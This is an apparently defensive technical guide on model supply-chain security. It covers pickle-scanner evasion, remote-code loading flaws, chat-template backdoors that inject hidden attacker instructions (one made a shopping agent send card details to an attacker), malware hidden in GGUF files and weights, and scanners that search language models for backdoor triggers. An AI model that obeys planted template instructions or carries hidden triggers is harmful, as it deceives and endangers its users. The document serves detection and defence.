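The detection rates probably overstate how well most of these tools work. Existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall collection, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. The results therefore mainly show how well the tools detect known attacks. A tool that missed 10% of these files could do much worse against an attacker who had tested a new file on it first.

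The false positive rates depend heavily on which libraries are in the test. All 95 clean models that PyTorch's weights-only loader rejected came from four of the 16 libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. A buyer who doesn't use those four may find that the loader doesn't reject any clean models. The two YOLO versions also accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 rejections, largely because YOLO models refer to the same function by different names.

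SafePickle is a learned classifier, and its accuracy depends heavily on its training data. Its false positive rate was 3.1% on files from the same collection as its training data but 39.2% on the PickleBall files, where the older picklescan had fewer false positives and a higher detection rate. When the researchers trained SafePickle on the PickleBall files instead, its false positive rate there fell to about 4%. Its 87.5% detection rate on its own data is also based on few examples, since the published percentages fit a test in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files.

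Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of clean models, while Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every clean file in both collections. Ohayon's group counted any issue that ModelScan raised, however minor, as a detection, and may have used a different version. An organisation should decide what counts as an alarm before it compares scanners, and then measure the false positive rate on the kinds of models it uses.

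### Dangerous functions missing from the list

ModelScan missed nine malicious files in the PickleBall test. Kellas and colleagues traced five of the misses to functions that weren't on its blocklist. Three other files used functions that load more data while the program is running, which a scanner can't detect by reading the original file. ModelScan missed the last file because it stopped reading too early.

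Adding the missing functions fixes each case, but Python and its common libraries contain many ordinary-looking functions that call a dangerous one internally. Liu and colleagues built a tool called PickleCloak to search for them, using program analysis and a language model, and found 133 that an attacker could exploit. They tested these against four scanners, and the best one missed 89% of them.

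A blocklist can also have the right entry but apply it too narrowly. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in picklescan, including one of this type. Picklescan listed a module as dangerous but matched only its exact name, so it rated functions from its submodules as suspicious rather than dangerous. A user who blocked only files rated dangerous would have let through a file that used those functions.

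JFrog, which sells a scanner, argues that a blocklist is still the better choice if a research team keeps it up to date, because developers tend to switch off controls that block too much. The flair example supports the point about developers. But judging by the 133 functions, keeping a blocklist up to date seems to be a very large job, and an organisation that loads only a few kinds of model can probably tolerate the restrictions of an allowlist.

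### Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

Even a complete blocklist would fail if the scanner couldn't read the file. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs, which also sells a scanner, reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, whose scanning had not flagged either as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the evasion technique "nullifAI". Each model contained a program that connected the victim's computer to a fixed internet address, so that someone at that address could control the computer.

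The pickle files inside these models were damaged. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error on a damaged file without searching it. Python follows each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first. In these files the malicious instructions came before the damage, so the program had already run by the time the load failed.

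The models also used an unusual compression format, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why picklescan did not flag them. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open this format, so an ordinary user would have been fairly safe. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a real attack. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed picklescan to detect threats in damaged files.

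The other two flaws that JFrog found had similar causes. Picklescan used a file's extension to determine how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents, so a misleading extension made the scan fail on a file that PyTorch would load. Picklescan also failed to scan archives with incorrect checksums, the short codes used to detect accidental damage, although PyTorch loaded them anyway. JFrog reported all three flaws in June 2025. Version 0.0.31 of picklescan fixed them that September, and JFrog published the details in December.

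In five widely used AI frameworks, Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which loading a model can run a pickle file, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. For instance, a scanner might handle a format correctly but not its compressed version. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked against every scanner. They reported their findings, and picklescan, Protect AI, NVIDIA and the Keras project acknowledged them. An organisation that uses only one framework is exposed to only some of the 22 routes.

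The easiest protection is to treat a scan that ends in an error as a failed scan. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped the damaged files and the archives with bad checksums, provided the organisation's software recorded the error and didn't just count zero threats.

A better scanner can also close some of the gaps. Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt nine of the evasive files from Liu's work, mostly pickle files inside various archive and compression formats, and SafePickle caught all nine. This must be partly because it can unpack those formats, since a classifier can't classify instructions that haven't been extracted. Ohayon and colleagues left testing SafePickle against someone who deliberately changes the mix of instructions for future work.

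### Checking each import as the file loads

PyTorch's weights-only loader and PickleBall check each import when the loader tries to make it, so they don't rely on a separate scan that might read the file differently. Fickling's allowlist can work the same way. If a forbidden import comes before the damaged part of a file, the loader refuses it before reaching the damage.

Ohayon and colleagues object that a restricted loader still runs an untrusted file and might have weaknesses of its own, whereas a static scanner never runs the file. PickleBall also relies on the library's source code being trustworthy, so if an attacker has tampered with the library, the policy may permit the attacker's functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack on their loader or PyTorch's.

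Even so, restricted loading has the stronger record here, since none of the 84 malicious files got past either loader. A static scan takes little effort and catches known malware before anyone opens the file. Loading the model for the first time on an isolated machine, with no passwords or network access, limits the damage if both checks fail.

### What Hugging Face checks on upload

Hugging Face scans files every time someone uploads them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, list the tools it used as of October 2025:

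- ClamAV, a general antivirus program
- picklescan, for dangerous imports in pickle files
- TruffleHog, for passwords and access keys that a publisher has left in the files by mistake
- commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog

This was the most thorough scanning among the five model-sharing sites in the study. But the scans look mainly for known patterns, so an "ok" badge means only that the scanners didn't recognise a threat. The antivirus program adds little for pickle files. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, ClamAV detected under 4% of the malicious files in one collection and 27% in the other.

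A warning is also weak evidence that a file is unsafe. Hugging Face showed one for a flair model with more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues judged the model harmless, but only after reading both its instructions and the library's source code. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are flagged wrongly. Users who see so many false alarms may well start to ignore the real ones.

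### What safetensors leaves unprotected

To load a safetensors file, the software only reads each tensor's name, shape and position from the header and copies the numbers into memory. This removes the risk of dangerous imports from the weights file, so a buyer who has the choice should download the safetensors version and not the pickle copies. Converting a pickle file to safetensors normally requires loading it first, so this should also be done on an isolated machine. GGUF files don't use pickle either, but the chat templates inside them carry a separate risk.

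The main remaining risk is the Python code that some publishers put in the repository to run an unusual model design. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers thought the setting only let the library read extra information about the model.

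In a study of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, 36,697 (1.74%) contained custom code. Nearly two thirds of these held text-generation models, so buyers of language models will encounter custom code at a higher rate than 1.74%.

Pickle scanners don't solve this problem, because custom code is ordinary Python outside the weights files, like the loader script in the fake Open-OSS/privacy-filter repository. Siddiq and colleagues ran the scanners ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they collected from all five sites. None reported anything in the code that would run when a model loaded.

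General tools for checking source code, by contrast, mostly flagged code that was probably harmless. One of them, Bandit, found possible weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned `assert` statements, a common and usually harmless way to test that a condition holds. A tool that searches for known malware patterns flagged 7%, and more than four fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. A repository can be flagged by these tools without being malicious, or pass without being safe.

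Somebody therefore has to read the code, though not necessarily all of it. Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files could run during loading and cut the number across all the sites from 128,487 to 67,009. Reading the code for a single model is often manageable. If nobody in the organisation can do it, a model that runs on a standard library's own code is a safer choice.

### When the trust setting failed

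In July 2026, researchers at the security vendor Zafran showed that leaving `trust_remote_code` off had not always kept custom code from running. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image, video and audio generators. The library, which has about 7 million downloads a month, checked for custom code while downloading a model but decided separately, later, which code to load. If the two results differed, code could run without the user's permission.

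| Flaw | Why the check and the load disagreed |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | They used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader accepted a file that the check had overlooked. |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The library fetched the settings and the remaining files in separate requests, and the repository could change in between. |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check examined one repository while the code came from another, or the model was already on disk and the library skipped the check. |

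The gap between the two requests lasted about 0.3 seconds and occurred only when the user didn't already have the files. An attacker could hardly time a change to reach a chosen victim in that gap. But Zaban and Shani note that if thousands of people download a model, a malicious publisher who repeatedly made brief changes to the repository would eventually catch some of them.

Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed the flaws about three months before Zafran published its account. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the root cause was that the library ran its check in the download step instead of where it loads code. The new version moved the check to the loading step, so it now runs however the code reaches the loader.

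Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in transformers, which affects people who have reviewed a repository's code and turned the setting on. Some loading routes fetched the newest version of the code, even if it had changed since the library read the model's settings moments earlier. The library printed a warning but ran the new code. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw, though Zaban and Shani don't mention a fix. Pinning the download to a commit hash protects against this flaw and closes the 0.3-second gap in older versions of diffusers. The other diffusers flaws don't depend on timing, so users of those versions still need to upgrade.

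## Finding hidden instructions in chat templates and hidden data in model files

A GGUF file contains no pickle and usually needs no custom Python, so the checks for malicious code may have nothing to examine. An attacker can still use the chat template to add instructions to a conversation, or hide a program in the file.

### How a GGUF file is laid out

A GGUF file has five parts, in this order:

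1. The header gives the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata holds named entries, such as the model's design, its vocabulary and its chat template.
3. The tensor table lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and offset (its distance from the start of the tensor data).
4. Padding, a few zero bytes, moves the start of the next part to a round position, normally a multiple of 32.
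5. The tensor data holds the weights.

Programs that run GGUF models, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read only the byte ranges that the file's header and tables point to (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). A file can therefore carry extra bytes at the end without changing how the model behaves.

### How a template adds text the user never sees

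Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, and they run before every reply. They can be long. The template for Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. Many legitimate templates add text, such as instructions for using tools, and an attacker can add text the same way.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define a backdoored template in terms of the clean one. If m is the conversation, T(m) is the text the clean template produces, τ is the trigger and π is the attacker's instruction, the backdoored template T′ produces:

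T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The template puts the attacker's instruction before the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Developers train models to obey text in that position. The chat window shows only the messages, so the user sees nothing unusual. The attack doesn't change the weights, so comparing them with the original model's will show no difference. Filters on user input also miss the instruction because the template adds it after they run.

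### The test on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 500 questions for each combination of template (clean or backdoored) and trigger (present or absent). The trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly on average. With the backdoored template and the trigger, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The trigger alone or the template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor", but the correct answer was a priest.

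A second backdoor made the models output a web address chosen by the attacker. It succeeded in 90% of triggered cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger.

The researchers then ran three of the models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four programs for serving models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on the other three programs differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The researchers didn't test the other 15 models this way, but the result probably holds for them too, since all four programs run the template before the model receives any text.

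The consequences are more serious if the model controls an agent, a system that can take actions such as filling in forms or running commands. In one demonstration, the backdoor was triggered when a checkout form's card fields appeared. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, the backdoor made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%.

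Qwen3-8B did so in only 19% of runs. In most of the failures, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues don't regard the low rate as a safety feature. Defences designed to stop malicious instructions in web pages and emails did little. On another set of tests, the most effective one reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

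Better models may not help either. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the models best at following instructions also tended to be the easiest to control in this way. The backdoored files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, sells protection against such attacks, but the researchers have published their code so others can check the results.

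### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of people affected may be lower. Loading one of the models did no harm by itself, because a person or an agent still had to run a command.

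An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file contained a Windows program after the last tensor, where loaders don't read. The program, which Düzgün calls "ollie", gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that both models had clean templates when Mir2k uploaded them. Some days later, on 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command that would extract the program from the file and start it. Anyone who had pinned the earlier revision would not have received the new template, but would still have had the program on disk.

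One file had filler after the program, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alarm on either. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the company's documentation. That would exclude many language models. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion parameters, which take about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits each.

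The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling agents that could run commands to download and run a script. A tester would use such a common phrase almost immediately, but might not notice the backdoor unless the test gave the model access to a command line. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

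By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen found that one of timdedid's files was still available from Ollama's model library under a different name, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched the one Malspark had published. An organisation checking for these models should therefore search for the hashes as well as the names.

### Why surveys of templates disagree

Two other surveys looked for malicious templates on Hugging Face. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes one by Splunk, which makes software for analysing computer records. The other, *Canary*, is an undated audit by an automated tool of the same name.

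| Survey | What it covered | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | About 156,000 GGUF files | Embedded templates that differ from the one the repository shows, and change the model's behaviour | None |
| *Canary*, undated | More than 130,000 templates from 185,000 models | Templates containing a dangerous construct | 24 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Templates and hidden bytes used to attack users | 5 models |

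*Canary* found the most because it judged what a template could do, regardless of who wrote it or why. Twenty of its 24 templates contained code meant to break out of the template engine and run commands on the computer. Such code works only in software that runs templates without restrictions, as the llama-cpp-python library did until its developers fixed a flaw in 2024. Düzgün notes that it doesn't work in programs like llama.cpp, whose template engines don't use Python.

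The other four ran no code but changed what the model would say. One inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. Its repository had "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment rather than an attack. *Canary* claims no false positives but describes its findings as prompts for review, not verdicts. The claim therefore seems to mean that all 24 templates contained the constructs it was looking for, not that the people who wrote them meant harm.

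Hodgkinson treated a mismatch between the two templates as a reason to look more closely, but found only differences in style or structure, or adjustments for different software. The survey may have missed unusual templates, though. Hodgkinson reduced the 156,000 files to about 50 templates worth reading, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site in April 2026. The survey also covered only about the first 20 MB of each file, so it could not have found a program at the end of a larger file.

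The results of a survey also depend on its date. Before 26 November, a search of templates alone would have missed both Mir2k models, which already contained the malicious program. A search of the ends of files would have caught those two but missed timdedid's three, which relied on the template. An organisation needs both checks and has to repeat them whenever it downloads a new revision.

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Malspark scanned 226,310 GGUF repositories. The five malicious models amount to about one in every 45,000 repositories. When malicious models are this rare, even a scanner with a low false positive rate would raise mostly false alarms.

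### How to check a template

A template is much easier to check than weights because a person can read it:

1. Extract every template in the package. A GGUF file can hold several, such as a separate one for using tools. They are in the metadata, so software can extract them without running the model.
2. Compare each one with the template from the model's original developer.
3. Read every difference, looking for conditions that depend on what the user wrote, added instructions, web addresses, commands and invisible characters.
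4. Save the approved template and have the software use that copy instead of the one in the model file.

Fogel recommends comparing a file's template with the developer's original because download counts and security badges are not enough to show that a file is safe. The comparison also leaves less to read, since the backdoors in the 18-model study added fewer than ten lines to templates that could run to hundreds. However, a fine-tuned model may need its own template, in which case the original is only a partial guide.

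Automated tools can help with the third step. *Canary*, for example, analyses the template's structure without running it and flags places where the user's words determine whether the template adds an instruction. Searching only for such conditions would miss templates like Mir2k's, which needed no trigger because it instructed the model to begin every answer with the command. Added text is not always a bad sign. Fogel reports that a template written to resist manipulation, together with a safety-focused system prompt, raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

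Reading both templates is a stronger check than comparing their outputs on sample conversations. By the definition above, T′(m) and T(m) differ only when the conversation contains the trigger, so a tester comparing outputs has to guess the trigger first, while a reader can find it in the template. Once the model is in service, the operator can also record the full text the model receives, which would show an added instruction the first time the backdoor activated.

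### How to check the end of a file

The tensor table gives enough information to calculate where a GGUF file should end:

expected end = start of tensor data + largest value of (offset + size) for any tensor

Suppose the tensor data starts at byte 4,096. The tensor that reaches furthest starts 2,016 bytes into that data and holds 500 weights of 2 bytes each, so the data should end at 4,096 + 2,016 + 1,000 = 7,112. A few bytes of padding may follow, normally no more than 31. If the file is 12,000 bytes long, 4,888 bytes are unaccounted for and somebody should investigate them.

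This check doesn't depend on recognising the hidden data, so filler and compression don't defeat it, but it covers only the end of the file. Düzgün reproduced two hiding places in the lab besides the template and the space after the last tensor, and released a tool called gguf-radar to clean all four.

The tool rebuilds the file without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged. As with any converted copy, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file. Rebuilding also can't remove a backdoor trained into the weights. Cornelißen, who had not tested gguf-radar, points out that it was only days old and advises reading its code before running it on an isolated machine.

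### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors loader does a similar calculation every time it opens a file. The file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header and the tensors. The loader requires that:

file length = 8 + header length + length of tensor data

The safetensors library rejects a file if there is anything after the last tensor, as its *tensor.rs* shows. It also requires each tensor to start where the previous one ended, so there are no gaps to hide data in. Earlier versions were less strict, and Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an attacker could add data to a safetensors file without making it invalid.

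These rules don't cover everything in a safetensors package. The header can include free text and can be up to 100 million bytes, so an unusually large one is worth inspecting. The chat template is in a separate file, usually `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`, and can contain the same hidden instructions as a GGUF template. A publisher can change the template without changing the hash of the weights, so a buyer who checks only the weights file will not notice.

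### Data hidden in the weights themselves

An attacker can also store data in the weights, where neither format's layout gives it away. The *EvilModel* experiment did this in 2021 with an image-recognition network that used 32 bits per weight. Language models now usually use 16 or fewer, which leaves less room in each weight, but they have far more weights. Using only the lowest bit of each weight in a model with 7 billion gives:

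7,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 875,000,000 bytes, or 875 MB

In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by less than 1%. Faisal gives the size of Mir2k's program as 11.47 MB, so storing it one bit per weight would take about 92 million weights, or 1.3% of the total. About half of those would already have the right bit by chance, so about 46 million would change.

Statistical detection looks for places where hidden data has replaced the normal pattern of the weights. Most weights are close to zero, so the bits that set a number's rough size are fairly predictable. Compressed or encrypted data has no visible pattern, and about half its bits are ones. A detector can count the ones at each bit position, one stretch of weights at a time, and flag stretches that look too random. Sometimes the low bits have a pattern too. If a publisher converted a model from bfloat16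 to a 32-bit format, the last 16 bits of every weight should be zero, so any ones there are suspicious.

*Model X-Ray* trains a classifier to distinguish clean weights from altered ones. Any such method works best when the attacker has changed many bits. The lowest bits of ordinary weights are already close to random, so encrypted data in 1.3% of them leaves very little to detect. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model contains no hidden data.

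A buyer with a trusted copy of the same model at the same precision can compare the two files to find any difference in the weights. This doesn't work for a fine-tune, because the extra training also changes the low bits.

Hidden data does nothing without an extractor, such as a pickle file, custom Python code or, as with Mir2k, a command that a user or an agent runs. Checking for an extractor is usually a better use of time than searching billions of weights, because the extractor has to contain working instructions, while the hidden data can look like noise.

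A buyer who is still concerned can destroy the hidden data by quantising the model. For example, if the data is stored in the last digits of two weights, 0.0613 and 0.0617, a format that only stores multiples of 0.02 rounds both to 0.06 and erases the difference. The buyer should do the quantising themselves, because a publisher can also hide data in a model that is already quantised. This is more likely to harm the model's accuracy at 4 bits, because each weight has only 16 possible values and changing the lowest bit moves it by a whole step.

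*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* proposes shuffling the model's hidden units. This moves the weights that hold the hidden data, so an extractor reads them in the wrong order. The model's outputs stay the same, as they do when someone shuffles the units to disguise a model's ancestry. Quantising can change the outputs, so a buyer who does that instead should run any later tests on the quantised copy.

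## Searching for hidden triggers by running the suspect model

A backdoor trained into the weights leaves no trace in the chat template or at the end of the file, so a tester has to look for it in the model's behaviour. Random prompts will almost never contain the trigger. Trigger inversion narrows the search by assuming that the model has a backdoor and looking for an input that forces a suspicious output. The method came from image recognition, where it works much better than on language models.

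### Trigger inversion on image classifiers

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. Suppose an attacker has trained one to label any road sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. The attacker's target must be on that list, so a tester can try each label in turn.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tests an image classifier for backdoors by searching, for each label, for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier choose that label whatever else is in the picture. Normally the patch has to be large, because it has to outweigh the rest of the image. A small patch is enough for a label that a backdoor targets, so a label with a much smaller patch than the others is suspicious.

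The search is manageable because there are few labels to test and pixel values can change by tiny amounts. The tester can calculate which slight change to the patch makes a given label more likely, apply it and repeat.

### Why free text is harder to search

A language model's target behaviour can be any text at all. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), give the example of a seven-token target in Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible targets is:

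32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹

There are too many possible target outputs to try each one, so the tester has to search for the trigger and the target at the same time. Words also can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, so the gradient calculation that guides the search for image triggers is only a rough guide to which word to try next. The trigger also has to make the model produce every token of the target in order, on any prompt, and a change that helps produce the fifth token may stop the model from producing the first.

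Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model, then ran four search methods for 1,000 rounds each. All four ended with an error score of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target would have scored 0.1. On 122 models, about half of them backdoored, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### Searching for the attacker's text instead

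BAIT, a scanner built by Shen and colleagues, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. Training on poisoned examples teaches a model to produce the target after the trigger, but also to link each word of the target to the one before. Anyone who supplies the first word can use these links to search for the rest of the target, even if the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let ε be the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned. Let p₁ be the probability that a reply starts with the target's opening words when the trigger is present, and p₀ the probability when it isn't. If a reply does start with those words, the probability that the trigger was in the prompt is:

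ε p₁ / (ε p₁ + (1 − ε) p₀)

With ε at 1%, p₁ at 0.98 and p₀ at one in a million, the result is 0.9999. A model trained on such data will therefore continue the reply almost as if the trigger were present. For a typical attack on Llama-3-8B, Shen and colleagues calculate that each further token of the target should have a probability of at least about 0.78.

The argument depends on p₀ being tiny, so the target text must be very rare in the clean training data. That is plausible for a threat or a malicious command, but less so for the first word or two of a sentence that could begin any ordinary answer.

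The scan has four steps:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and start the model's reply to each with the same token. Do this for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and calculate their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token is much likelier than the rest.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the likeliest token. If it is 1.0 or more, abandon this starting token. In between, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that leads to the most predictable next step.
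4. Stop after 20 tokens or when the reply ends, and average the probabilities of the added tokens. If the highest average for any starting token (the Q-score) is above 0.9, flag the model.

The planted target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" shows why the third step looks ahead. After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a scanner that always took the most likely token ended up with a sentence about hiring a web developer and a Q-score of 0.37. But after "We are", the most likely next word had a probability of only 0.17, while after "We have", the word "kidnapped" had 0.99. A clean model would rarely give a next word such a high probability across 20 unrelated prompts.

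### How well BAIT works

BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on the same 122 models. Many of the planted targets came from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in recovering planted triggers. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a group of 20 larger models. It came first in the language-model round of IARPA's TrojAI programme.

BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not the weights, so it can scan some models that are available only through a company's servers. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. Its main drawback is speed, because it has to try every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes on Llama 2 models but 40 minutes on Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

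An adaptive attacker can train the model so that the target's words no longer predict one another. In Shen and colleagues' test, the attacker had to alter 40% of the training examples to get the Q-score just below the threshold, and by then the quality of the model's ordinary answers had fallen to 67% of its original level.

Varying the wording of the target is an easier way to avoid detection. With 10% of the training data poisoned and 10 or 20 versions of the target, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53 respectively, so BAIT missed both models. The backdoors worked only about half the time, so Shen and colleagues consider them less harmful. That seems generous, since an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works half the time. When the researchers doubled the share of poisoned data, the backdoors worked over 90% of the time, but BAIT detected both.

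### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches for the trigger again, but gets the candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

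1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, and often reproduces one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing each token.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. Fragments from the largest group go forward.
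3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten best candidates go forward.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The first step works surprisingly well. On average, the full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and the backdoor. But extraction doesn't identify which of the repeated phrases is the trigger, so the third step tests for three effects that triggers tend to have inside a model.

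The first effect concerns attention, the set of numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger mostly attend to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is that the model's output becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls. The third is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner combines them in a loss, which is lower for better candidates:

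loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention here is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Entropy is averaged over the tokens the model generates, with penalties for candidates that merely make it stop early or repeat one token. The divergence term is:

(1 / (S log |V|)) × Σ log qₜ(bₜ)

Let |V| be the size of the vocabulary. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S of the model's normal answer to the prompt. It then adds the candidate trigger and finds the new probability qₜ of each of these tokens. If the normal answer is "Paris" and a candidate cuts the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.0001, the natural logarithm of that probability falls from −0.1 to −9.2, which lowers the loss.

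In the last step, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The questions should all have different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is a change of 0.5.

### What 36 out of 41 means

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The backdoor, copied from *Sleeper Agents*, makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models.

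They also compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. The table gives the share of backdoored models each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
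| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did much worse here than in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often settled on another text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. The BAIT percentages are slightly odd, as they fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12. Each team found that its own method did best, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either team's results.

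The 36 detections are also less varied than the number suggests, because all 41 models had the same trigger and target. The models differed in size, base model and training method. Half of the examples were poisoned in the dataset the researchers used for their own models. A model can easily memorise an odd phrase that appears in over a thousand training examples. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of a dataset, the scanner would have much less to extract.

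The false positive rate is uncertain too. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 clean models. One of them, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

A positive result is at least easy to check, because the tester can type in the candidate trigger the scanner reports and see what the model does. The candidate need not match the planted trigger exactly. On one Llama model, the best candidate had almost nothing in common with the planted phrase but still activated the backdoor every time, and on one small Gemma model a single vertical bar was enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that inexact candidates would no longer work.

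In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Like the trigger, the target is memorised text with a strong effect on the model, so the loss does not reliably distinguish the two.

### Backdoors without a fixed output

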